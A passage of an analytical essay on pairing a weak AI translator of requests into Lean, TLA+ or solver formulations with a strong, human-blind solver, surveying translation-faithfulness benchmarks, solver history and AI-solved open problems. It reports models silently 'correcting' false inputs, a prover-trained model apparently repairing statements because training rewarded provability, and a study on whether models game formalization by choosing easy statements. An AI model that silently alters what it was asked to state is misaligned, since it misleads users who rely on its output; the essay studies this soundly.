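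LawZero presents Scientist AI mainly as a research tool and a safeguard for other AI systems, but a similar predictor could help with translation. An ordinary program could write several formal versions of a request and have the predictor estimate how likely the person would be to accept each one as what they meant. For the extreme value theorem, the predictor might give version A a probability of 0.95 and the trivial version C only 0.02, and the program would then send A to the solver. However, if the program searched millions of versions for the highest score, it might find one that scored well only because the predictor was wrong.

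This design would also lower the limit on usefulness in some cases. Before releasing an answer, Scientist AI estimates how much it would add to the chance of harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. That would stop it from helping someone make a deadly toxin, but it might also block useful chemistry. Developers also may not be able to build a predictor this good. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant training methods only on theories in particular domains, with descriptions short enough for fairly small neural networks.

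Part of the safety gain remains. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would encourage this. But the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the predictor. Bengio and colleagues had already explained that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result.

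A translator that asks the solver a question, studies the answer and chooses the next question works in much the same way. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, goes further and predicts that Scientist AI will have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. LawZero addresses the problem of agency by putting the steps that choose and act in ordinary code, which engineers can read. Engineers could then limit a translator to ten questions per request, for example, or require a person to approve each one. This is safer than hidden planning inside a neural network, but each restriction makes the pair slower or less useful.

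### Leaving the hardest statements to people

The remaining option is for people to write the difficult specifications, as Kumar and Garrabrant originally asked. The translator would handle routine requests and fill in details, so it could stay weak.

This limits the pair to what skilled people have time to write. If 1,000 specialists each work 1,600 hours a year and need 40 hours per specification, they can write 40,000 specifications a year. A stronger solver does not raise that number unless it takes over some of their other work. Reusing specifications would help, as it does with mathematical libraries, but it would help less with street plans because each town is different.

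Solving a few well-chosen problems might still be very useful. Garrabrant suggested that people might be able to turn the design of a quantum computer into mathematical questions. Another participant proposed looking for a way to extract as much useful information as possible from any lump of biological chemicals, which could help with brain scanning. Both examples are speculative. When someone asked for a plausible path from such a system to solving the larger problems of AI safety, Garrabrant could not give a good one based on current physics.

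This option keeps more of the safety gain than the other two. The solver stays blind except for what it can infer from the problems people choose, and the system with information about people stays weak. But this works only while people do the formulation themselves. If the translator drafts 40 specifications a day and a tired specialist approves them all, the translator is doing the formulation again. The specialist's employer then has a reason to buy a better translator, and commercial pressure towards general agents adds to that incentive.

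## How often today's translators change the meaning

How much a better translator would help depends partly on how often today's translators get the meaning wrong. Researchers have measured this mostly in mathematics, where Lean can quickly check whether a statement compiles, meaning that it is well-formed. All three versions of the extreme value theorem compile, so researchers also need to count the compiling statements that differ in meaning from the original.

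### Theorems from textbooks

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean, with the proofs left blank. Because a theorem can have several good Lean versions, two language models graded the translations instead of matching them to a single correct answer. Each translation that compiled received a faithfulness score from 0 to 10 from both graders, and it passed if both scores were at least 9. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations from a separate system.

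The translator that people checked most thoroughly was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It could look up definitions in Mathlib, ask a smaller specialised model for a first draft, and read Lean's error messages before trying again. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements but passed for only 57.7 per cent. (In June, Zhang and colleagues had published figures of 89.5 and 60.5 per cent, from a larger set of 400 statements.) Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. At least 54 of the agent's 198 compiling translations, or 27 per cent, had therefore changed the meaning.

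One of the 54 began as the fact that any nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib sets the inverse of a matrix that has none to 0, so that the operation always returns a value. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The textbook leaves unstated that every matrix in the set has an inverse, much as mathematicians leave "nonempty" out of the extreme value theorem. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2, so even people who know the subject can miss such an error or disagree about how much it matters.

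Lean's error messages caused many of the agent's mistakes as well as most of its successes. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling translations, of which 45 passed. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, of which 127 passed. The messages added 82 translations that the graders passed, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can end up with a different statement, as Bastounis and colleagues warned. A cautious designer could withhold the error messages, but the translator would then produce no compiling translation for three quarters of the requests.

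Two models trained mainly to write Lean proofs translated worse than two general models. With a single attempt at each statement, the provers passed on 4.6 and 6.2 per cent of the statements, while the general models passed on 19.8 and 27.3 per cent. The provers often started on a proof instead of following the instructions. Designers who pair a translator with a solver therefore can't assume that a strong solver would also translate well.

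### Requests that contain a mistake

Nearly all the textbook statements were true, but people's own requests often contain errors. A translator may then make a silent correction, turning a flawed input into a true formal statement without telling anyone. FaithformBench, a 2026 test, measures this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it false, and three language models judged that 97.8 per cent of the changes had worked. Each translator then received both versions of every step.

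A small prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. If it proved the translation of a false step, or disproved the translation of a valid one, the translator must have changed the meaning. This gives only a lower bound on the error rate, because the prover couldn't settle every statement and because a translator that turned every valid step into "1 = 1" and every false step into "1 = 2" would show no errors.

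FaithformBench tested four small models that other teams had fine-tuned to write Lean statements, and four large general models. Among the small models, Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps, but on the three harder sets of problems, the prover also proved its translations of false steps most often. A likely reason is that Goedel's training rewarded provable statements, and the easiest way to make a false statement provable is to repair it. All four general models made fewer silent corrections than the small ones. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had a lower overall error rate than Goedel on every set.

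One silent correction started from a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45, but the altered step gave 51. Kimina, another of the small models, copied the false equation into Lean exactly but made x a natural number instead of a real one, a change that a person comparing only the equations would miss. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

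General models also made this kind of mistake. When a step gave the length of a line segment as 12 instead of 13, GPT-5.2 left out the line segment and wrote "12 = 12". When a step gave a customer's change as the amount paid plus the cost, Claude Opus 4.7 used that equation as both an assumption and the statement for Lean to prove.

Obvious errors may be the most likely to disappear in translation. In a second version of the test, a simple program made the changes, for example by changing the last number in a step or swapping a plus for a minus. The prover then proved Goedel's translations of false steps about 9 to 11 percentage points more often on the harder sets. The program sometimes left a step true by accident, but this probably explains only part of the increase, because the other three small models' figures rose by at most 5 points.

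These results don't show that capability alone prevents silent corrections. The general models are much larger than the fine-tuned ones and had different training. Their prompt also included an instruction never to correct mistakes, with examples of false statements translated without correction. Some of their advantage may come from that instruction, which a designer could give to a weak translator too.

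An instruction may not be enough, though. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built LeanSide, a system that checks students' proofs, and tested it with 23 people taking a university course in linear algebra. LeanSide translates each step of a proof into Lean, tries to prove it, and then translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematical language so that the student can compare it with the original. Experts found that LeanSide changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2 per cent) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (about 19 per cent).

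In 12 cases the student had made a mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, so the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean rejects such a statement as ill-formed, so the translator revised it until it compiled, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. A translator can avoid this only if it can report that a request makes no formal sense as written.

The read-back limited the damage. LeanSide generates it from the Lean code alone, so when the translation corrects a student's mistake, the read-back differs from what the student wrote. Students recognised 83 per cent of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake because the system had corrected it. But the researchers asked them about every step, and people working alone would probably notice less. The students who missed an unfaithful step had usually seen a green mark beside it and moved on to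 the steps with error messages.

### Formal models of working software

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models formally describe computer programs, which already have exact rules. The models had to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language that engineers use to specify programs with many parts running at once. The systems range from a lock of about 200 lines to ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers and has more than 5,000 lines of leader-election code.

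The test measures conformance, Cheng and colleagues' term for agreement between the formal model and the real program. They add logging to the program, run it, and check whether the model allows the logged behavior. The score is n_c / n_t, where n_t is the number of different actions in the logged code and n_c is the number of those actions that the check covers without finding a mismatch. For the lock, the actions include acquiring and releasing it. A separate score covers invariants, such as the rule that two threads never hold the lock at once.

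Slides for *SysMoBench* report scores of about 100 per cent on the lock. On Etcd's version of Raft, the best score was 67 per cent, and most models' attempts contained syntax errors. Newer models write nearly perfect syntax but still struggle with the rest. According to SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, the latest models average 46 per cent for conformance, which is the figure Tolmach and Klaus cited for agreement with real code, and 41 per cent for invariants. Claude's copy of the original Raft paper is one example of the problem. In another, Claude Sonnet described ZooKeeper's leader election with a standard template that did not match the program's data structures, and the resulting model allowed states that real servers never reach.

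The 46 per cent is an average share of actions, so it doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the models were faithful. A partly wrong model can still be useful, and AI-written models for SysMoBench reproduced five critical bugs in real systems. The task was easier than a typical request in one way, because the researchers listed the actions the model had to include and the details it should leave out. But a translator that can run its own checks may do much better than these averages. The programming news site daily.dev, in its summary of the SIGOPS article, reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed significantly better.

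### Whole books and long proofs

Longer translations are more likely to contain an error. If a translator gets 1 per cent of statements wrong and its errors are independent, it will get all of 100 statements right about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, but one bad definition can make every statement that relies on it wrong, so the result for a library may be better or worse than this.

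In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code with 45,000 verified declarations (named definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56 per cent of one book's target statements. Jack McCarthy looked through them, could not find one without a fatal error, and concluded that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful.

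These comments concern particular books that Bastounis and colleagues chose to support an argument, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. They do show that a translation can be very poor even when it contains many verified declarations. Meta had checked for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. Nugent's observation also suggests that the translator depended on definitions that experts had already written. That would suit people who want a modest translator to work from a vetted library, but it is a problem for anyone who needs a new library.

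*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* describes a more careful attempt in a field that Mathlib hardly covers. A coding agent translated a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, and the researchers checked whether the result kept the textbook's meaning as well as whether Lean accepted it. They found recurring kinds of unfaithful translation in their agent's work and in the output of two other projects.

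OpenAI published a written proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down in finite time, together with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found a different kind of mismatch, in the intermediate steps. One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The written proof requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, but the Lean code requires m + 5. Elsewhere, the written proof bounds a term involving pressure, while the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

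Neither gap affects the theorem, which the Lean code proves in a different way. But the code doesn't verify the written argument, so the paper could contain an error even though its conclusion is true. A read-back that presented the written proof as the one Lean had checked would mislead mathematicians who want to reuse the method. Such gaps may be getting easier to find. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it identified the mismatch in a little over three minutes. However, they had told it where to look, and checking its answers by hand took much longer.

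### Whether stronger models make fewer mistakes

Zhang and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, translate their textbook statements, with one attempt per statement and no tools. This time GPT-5.2 was the only grader. For translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, Claude Opus 5.5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the translator or the grader was wrong.

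| Translator | Compiled | Passed | Known errors among translations that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that a more capable translator makes fewer mistakes. The older model needed tools to get most statements to compile, and more than a quarter of those translations were wrong. The newer models got more statements to compile without tools, and the reviewers found four errors in 432 compiling translations.

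The last column is a lower bound, because it counts only errors in translations that the graders rejected. A human expert judged about 4 per cent of the older agent's passing translations to be wrong. At that rate, each of the newer models would have about eight more errors, giving error rates of roughly 4 and 5 per cent. These rates are probably too high, since a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for a grader to miss. But the textbooks are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work.

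Most of the newer models' failures were not translation errors at all. Of their 54 failed translations, the review attributed 50 to mistakes by the grader, defects in the textbook statements, or both. In nine cases Lean proved that two translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. Suppose a translator gets a fraction e of its compiling statements wrong, and a grader rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones and passes a fraction m of the unfaithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is

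e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10 per cent and the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of the rejections are real errors. This falls to 8 per cent when the translator is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. At that lower error rate, a pair that relied on the grader would send back mostly good translations, and the people who checked the rejections might stop taking them seriously.

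Language models can also be inconsistent when judging whether a translation is faithful. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), two models reviewed 225 Lean statements that automatic checks had flagged, and both judged the same 17 faithful. The researchers then pointed out that Lean accepted two answers where the original problem seemed to have only one, and asked why the models had judged the statements faithful. Both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The second verdicts may be right, since the question contained real evidence, but each model was wrong about every statement either before or after it. Comparing translations with reference versions is not always more reliable, because the references can be unfaithful too. *Ground False* reports that between 4.8 and 60.0 per cent of the reference statements in each of six collections were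 unfaithful.

Zhang and colleagues also had the same three people review the passed and failed translations by Aristotle, a Lean-based reasoning system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced 53 translations that compiled, and a majority of the reviewers judged six of them (11 per cent) unfaithful. The sample is small, but the figure doesn't depend on a language model's grades.

A more capable model can still repair a flawed request. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument as Lean code that compiled, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A helpful assistant might well do this, and because the code had to compile, its only real alternative was to refuse.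 But a student who wanted to know whether the original proof worked could have concluded that it did.

A capable model might also deliberately choose an easy statement if it has to write both the statement and the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that they do this systematically. Between 87 and 99 per cent of their output compiled, but some mistranslations were consistent enough to escape detection, so the result is less reassuring about the models' accuracy than about whether they choose easy statements on purpose.

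Most of these tests don't let the translator talk with the user. The students' corrections in LeanSide suggest that a translator could avoid some errors by asking questions such as "Do you mean that every matrix in the set has an inverse?" Other errors would be more common in practice, because the tests all start from a theorem, a proof step or a program, not from a wish, such as for a street plan that residents will enjoy, where the translator must first decide what to ask.

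Even for textbook mathematics, it is unclear whether the newest models are reliable enough for costly decisions. The engineer with the £99,000 machine needs a translator that is right more than 99 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra made one known error in 214 translations that compiled, which puts it just above that level, but two undetected errors would put it below. The models that come closest are also among the strongest general models of their time, and the pair's designers want to avoid using such a model as the translator. An older, weaker model such as GPT-5.2 would be much less reliable, at least until weaker models improve.

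## What happened where one half improved faster than the other

If a translator limits a solver's usefulness, then improving the solver but not the translator should eventually stop helping. Nobody can yet test this with a superhuman, human-blind solver. But researchers have paired different language models with different solvers, and in some older fields solvers improved greatly while people kept writing the problems by hand.

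### Word problems for an exact solver

In 2023 several research groups had language models translate logic puzzles for a solver instead of reasoning through the puzzles themselves. LINC used Prover9, a theorem prover for statements built from "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". SatLM used Z3, which checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Logic-LM used both, along with Pyke, a simpler program that applies if-then rules to a list of facts, and it let the model correct its translation after an error. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) explains that errors of reasoning no longer matter in systems like these, since the model only has to pick out the right facts and translate them correctly.

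Because each group chose its own solvers, nobody could tell how much of a good score came from the model rather than the solver. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, therefore paired each of four language models with each of the three solvers. One of their tests was ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in plain English with rules like "Green people are blue". Each model saw one worked example before translating the puzzles. A translation the solver couldn't run counted as no answer. The table gives the share of ProofWriter puzzles each combination got right when the answer could be true, false or unknown.

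| Language model | With Z3 | With Prover9 | With Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 95.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.9% | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Command R+ | 87.0% | 56.7% | 51.5% |

With Prover9, scores ranged from 57 to 96 per cent depending on the model. The solver mattered just as much, since Gemini got 37 per cent right with Pyke and 91 per cent with Z3.

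Most of the losses came before any solving began, even though the results look like a large return on a better solver. Z3 could run 75 per cent of GPT-4o's translations and gave the right answer for 74.2 per cent of the full set, so a stronger Z3 could have added less than one percentage point. The solvers differed mainly in how easily the models could write in each solver's language. GPT-4o, the strongest model, wasn't always the best at this, and did worse with Z3 than the three other models.

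Lam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the share of translations that Prover9 could run and the share of right answers. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a translation that doesn't run can't produce a right answer. The correlation also obscures some wrong answers from translations that ran without an error message. Prover9 ran 87 per cent of Gemini's translations, but more than a quarter of those produced a wrong answer.

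Some translation failures had trivial causes. When Lam and colleagues tried to rerun SatLM's experiment on ProofWriter, the share of translations that ran fell from 99 to 20 per cent because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. They allowed for missing brackets in their main tests. A designer who notices such a fault can raise the limit that translation sets on the system with a few lines of code, without making the translator more capable.

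Other failures came from the English. FOLIO, a test that experts wrote in more natural language, was much harder, and the best combination, GPT-4o with Prover9, got only 66.5 per cent right. GPT-4o split "Eastern wild turkey" into two properties, being Eastern and being a wild turkey, although "Eastern" means nothing by itself here. GPT-3.5 turned "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" into a formula that rules out both. The researchers corrected this to say that Marvin comes from exactly one of them, which is hardly obvious from the sentence. In another example, people like Mark love barbecue, and the question is whether Mark is human. Any reader can answer, but the solver can't unless the translator adds the missing fact, just as it had to add "nonempty" to the extreme value theorem.

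Longer chains of reasoning harmed translation much less. With most solvers, the GPT models and Gemini wrote about as many usable translations for puzzles that needed five steps of inference as for puzzles that needed two. Only Command R+ generally got worse. People who favour a modest translator would expect this, since a puzzle can take more steps to solve without being harder to state.

Overall, these experiments favour the view that translation sets the limit, because the puzzles were so easy for existing solvers that a stronger one could hardly have improved the results with any translator. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about a superhuman solver. The language models tested are also old, and newer ones translate textbook mathematics with far fewer errors.

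### Optimisation problems that people write by hand

Mathematical optimisation has a much longer record, with people as the translators. Linear programming finds the quantities that give the lowest cost or highest profit while keeping simple sums within limits, such as the hours available in a factory. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder to solve. For example, a power plant is either on (1) or off (0).

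The first sizeable linear program solved by the standard method was a search for a cheap diet, with 77 variables and 21 constraints. The calculation took 120 person-days, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading linear programming solver about 3,300 times faster, and better computers made it another 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of more than five million times. For mixed-integer programs, Bixby compared successive versions of the same software, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical computers. Multiplying the gains between versions gave a speedup of more than 29,000 times from algorithms alone.

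That last number depends heavily on the method. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi that compared the first and last of those versions directly and found an average speedup of only 68. The gap is probably mainly due to how each method treats problems that the old software could not finish. If a program is stopped after eight hours, a direct comparison counts only those eight hours, however much longer the program would have needed. Lodi also gave a figure that is easier to interpret. With a limit of a little over eight hours per problem, the 1991 version solved 15 per cent of the test problems, and the 2007 version solved 67 per cent on the same hardware.

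Koch and colleagues measured how much faster software for mixed-integer problems became between 2001 and 2020. On problems that both old and new software could solve, algorithms made it about 50 times faster and hardware about 20 times, or 1,000 times in total. They consider the problems that the old software could not solve more important. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old programs could not solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new ones solved these in 104 seconds on average. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that progress has continued since, partly through graphics processors.

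Some of the people writing the problems were ready to use this speed because they already had models that no one had been able to solve. Bixby quotes Max Shaw, who took over an early mixed-integer program in 1965, as saying that its users were excited because they "had never been able earlier to get optimal results". They applied it to moving factories, investing in refineries and choosing coal mines to close. Koch and colleagues also note that people write models that current solvers can handle, so collections of test problems contain few of the models that people would write if solvers were better.

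The scheduling of power plants shows this in detail. Each day, a grid operator must decide which plants to run in each hour of the next day or two, and at what level, so that they meet the expected demand at the lowest cost. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe how the problem looks to a solver. For each plant, let u(t) be 1 if the plant is on in hour t and 0 if it is off. Let v(t) be 1 if it starts up in that hour, and w(t) be 1 if it shuts down. Then

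u(t) − u(t − 1) = v(t) − w(t).

If the plant is off at eight o'clock and on at nine, the left side is 1, so v must be 1 at nine. Many plants also have to stay on for a minimum number of hours, M, after starting. One way to write this is

u(t) + u(t + 1) + … + u(t + M − 1) ≥ M × v(t).

With M = 3 and a start at nine, the right side is 3, so the plant has to be on at nine, ten and eleven. Similar rules cover fuel costs, start-up costs and how quickly a plant can change its output.

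American grid operators used to solve this problem with approximate methods. They began switching to mixed-integer solvers in 2005, starting with PJM, an operator in the eastern United States. Knueven and colleagues quote an estimate that the change saves $5 billion a year. Faster solvers made these savings possible without any change in the operators' aim, which for decades had been to meet demand as cheaply as possible.

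The way the rules are written affects how long the solver takes, even when every version permits exactly the same schedules. On test problems for California's grid, the same solver took between 57 and 147 seconds on average, depending on which of six versions it was given. The simple formula for the pair's usefulness leaves out this effect of the translator's wording on the solver's chance of success. Writing a version that is faster to solve takes knowledge of solvers, not of people, so a human-blind solver might be able to do the rewriting itself. Commercial solvers already do some of it automatically.

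Even in 2018, grid operators were simplifying their problems because solvers couldn't handle the full versions. They usually included only a small fraction of the limits on transmission lines, and they replaced the physics of alternating current with simpler linear rules. Engineers knew how to write the fuller problem, so the solver was still the weaker half in that field.

One such simplification involved combined-cycle plants, which have gas turbines and a steam turbine that uses their waste heat. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, had always modelled each plant either as a single block or as separate units. Some plants also have a duct burner, which adds power within about ten minutes but may then have to stay on for two hours. A single-block model omits that restriction, so the solver can't account for it. *Enhanced Combined Cycle Modeling* (Wang, Rosenwald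 and colleagues, 2018) reports that power companies had wanted a richer model since 2011, with up to seven configurations for each plant, but the solver could not finish in time. Better formulations and faster solvers made the richer model practical, and MISO expected benefits of $14 million to $34 million a year. MISO (2020) reports that improved formulations alone cut solving time by 66 per cent in a prototype of the model.

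The gain then went unused because an organisation first had to replace its computer systems, not because the translator or the solver held it up. In July 2018, MISO postponed the richer model until it had a new market platform, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Delays Combined Cycle Model Update* (2018). FERC (2024), the federal energy regulator, later described similar models as part of market software that PJM was still waiting for.

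Optimisation is the best historical evidence that improvements in solvers can keep producing gains for decades while the people stating the problems improve much more slowly. The main reservation is that these people were engineers who knew both power plants and solvers, not weak translators, and that researchers spent years improving the formulations. A weak language model could reuse those formulations, but it might not have been able to produce them.

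A superhuman solver would also soon handle every transmission line and the true physics, leaving no known simplifications to remove. Operators would then have to find something else to ask for. Real solvers are not close to that point. Koch and colleagues do expect diminishing returns, but in improving the solver itself, because each new algorithmic idea helps fewer problems than the last. Faster computers also help little. The old software needed between two and 24 hours for only 14 of the problems they tested, so a computer 12 times as fast would have brought only those 14 under two hours.

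### When mathematicians run short of open problems

Mathematics went through a change like this within months in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The results came mainly from general AI models. The problems had been on record for years, so they needed little translation, and the gain came almost entirely from stronger solving.

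Solving has also become cheap. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (units of text) needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000.

Counting solved problems is a rough way to measure progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the rate of solving problems on existing lists a crude metric and finds it hard to put a value on AI's contributions. A famous problem may matter little to anyone outside its field. A list can also change without any new mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list.

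The problems on the same website needed a translator even though Erdős had already stated them. He sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and the site's curator, Thomas Bloom, had to work out the most sensible version of each. A solver given the literal wording might have answered a question that Erdős did not mean to ask.

Whether returns diminish depends on what happens as the stock of stated problems shrinks. Suppose a field has 100 open problems and mathematicians state four new ones at the end of each year. A solver that settles 4 per cent of the open problems each year settles four, so the stock stays at 100. The table compares this solver with two stronger ones.

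| Share of open problems settled each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 27 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 109 |
| 90% | 90 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 116 |

Raising the share of the stock that the solver settles each year from 4 to 50 per cent adds 89 solved problems over five years, while raising it from 50 to 90 per cent adds about six. In the long run all three solvers settle four problems a year, because people state four new ones a year. More generally, if people state *a* problems a year and the solver settles a share *p* of the stock each year, the stock levels off at *a*/*p*. The solver then settles *p* × *a*/*p* = *a* problems a year, whatever its strength.

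However, solved problems can suggest new ones. Let *r* be the average number of new problems that people state as a result of each solution. If *r* is less than 1, the long-run rate is *a*/(1 − *r*), which still doesn't depend on the solver. With *r* = ½, for example, the rate doubles to eight a year. If *r* is 1 or more, the stock never runs down, and a stronger solver keeps helping indefinitely.

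Nobody seems to have measured *r*, and it could rise or fall. If the Fields medallists are right that machine solutions will lead to fewer new ideas, *r* will fall. But people are still deliberately adding to the stock. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a new collection of open problems, which Epoch sorted into tiers of significance with mathematicians' help. AI systems can also propose questions, though a weak translator may not be able to choose good ones.

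For now the solver still matters a great deal, since 68 of djbinder's top 100 problems remained open in early December. At the same pace, solving them would take about another year, though they may well be harder than the ones already solved. So the 2026 results suggest that a modest translator is enough in the short run. They suggest the opposite for a superhuman solver, which could solve the open problems almost at once. After that, its usefulness would depend largely on who supplies the questions.

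### Code with a specification but no proof

In verified software, AI systems have sometimes had good specifications but been too weak to use them. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on two collections of small programming tasks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task came with a formal specification in Lean, so the models did not need to translate anything.

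A model first wrote a program to meet the specification. If the program compiled and passed a set of tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove the program wrong by finding an input on which it broke the specification. The table shows the results for the 189 tasks in Verina.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
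| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% |
| Passed the tests, but neither proved correct nor proved wrong | 59.8% | 53.4% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Did not compile | 19.6% | 23.8% |

On VeriBench, each model proved one program correct out of 153. Neither model proved any of its programs wrong on either collection. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. If all of Claude's undecided programs on Verina were correct, a perfect prover would raise the share with a proof from 15 to 75 per cent, with no change to the translation.

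This is the clearest case here of a solver that limits the whole system, but it is weak evidence about a superhuman solver. The tasks are single functions, each with a reference program already proved correct. The models also had to fit each response into 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. Later in 2026, Claude helped to find and check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the difficulty with short programs may not last. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that a stronger prover would shrink the undecided group, though they expect larger programs to enlarge it again.

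Stronger provers would also make the quality of the specifications matter more. To show that the method works on real software, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six known bugs in widely used Python libraries. The specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines, but the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each case. They also picked these six from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the library.

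One of the bugs was in a function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. For the list [1, 0], the only derangement is [0, 1]. The faulty function compared each candidate with the sorted list, [0, 1], instead of the original, so it accepted [1, 0], which moves nothing. The specification requires every item to have moved in any candidate the function accepts. This catches the bug but doesn't require the function to accept anything. The researchers left out that requirement on purpose, because they only wanted to separate the faulty code from the corrected code. If a translator sent the same specification to a strong solver as a request for a new program, the solver could return one that rejects every candidate, along with a valid proof.

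## Whether a strong solver can correct a weak translator

A strong solver could have exposed the loose specification for derangements before anyone relied on it. If the translator requested two programs that both meet the specification but behave differently, the solver could return one that accepts [0, 1] as a derangement of [1, 0] and one that rejects everything. Anyone who knows what a derangement is could tell which program is right, and their answer would show that the specification needs another condition.

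People who hope to make a strong solver more useful without a stronger translator rely on checks the solver can run. The solver can't read the request, but it can work out what a formal statement implies, whether its assumptions conflict, and how it differs from other versions.

### Refutations and contradictions

The simplest check is for the solver to try to prove the negation of the statement. This would catch version B of the extreme value theorem, which leaves out "nonempty", and the false textbook translation about sets of matrices.

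A refutation points to a bad translation only if the original claim was true. An engineer who asks whether a design is safe may get a refutation because the design is unsafe. The translator should therefore pass on the counterexample as well as the verdict. A counterexample in which there are no permitted settings shows that the translation went wrong, but one in which the design fails at full speed may reveal a real flaw.

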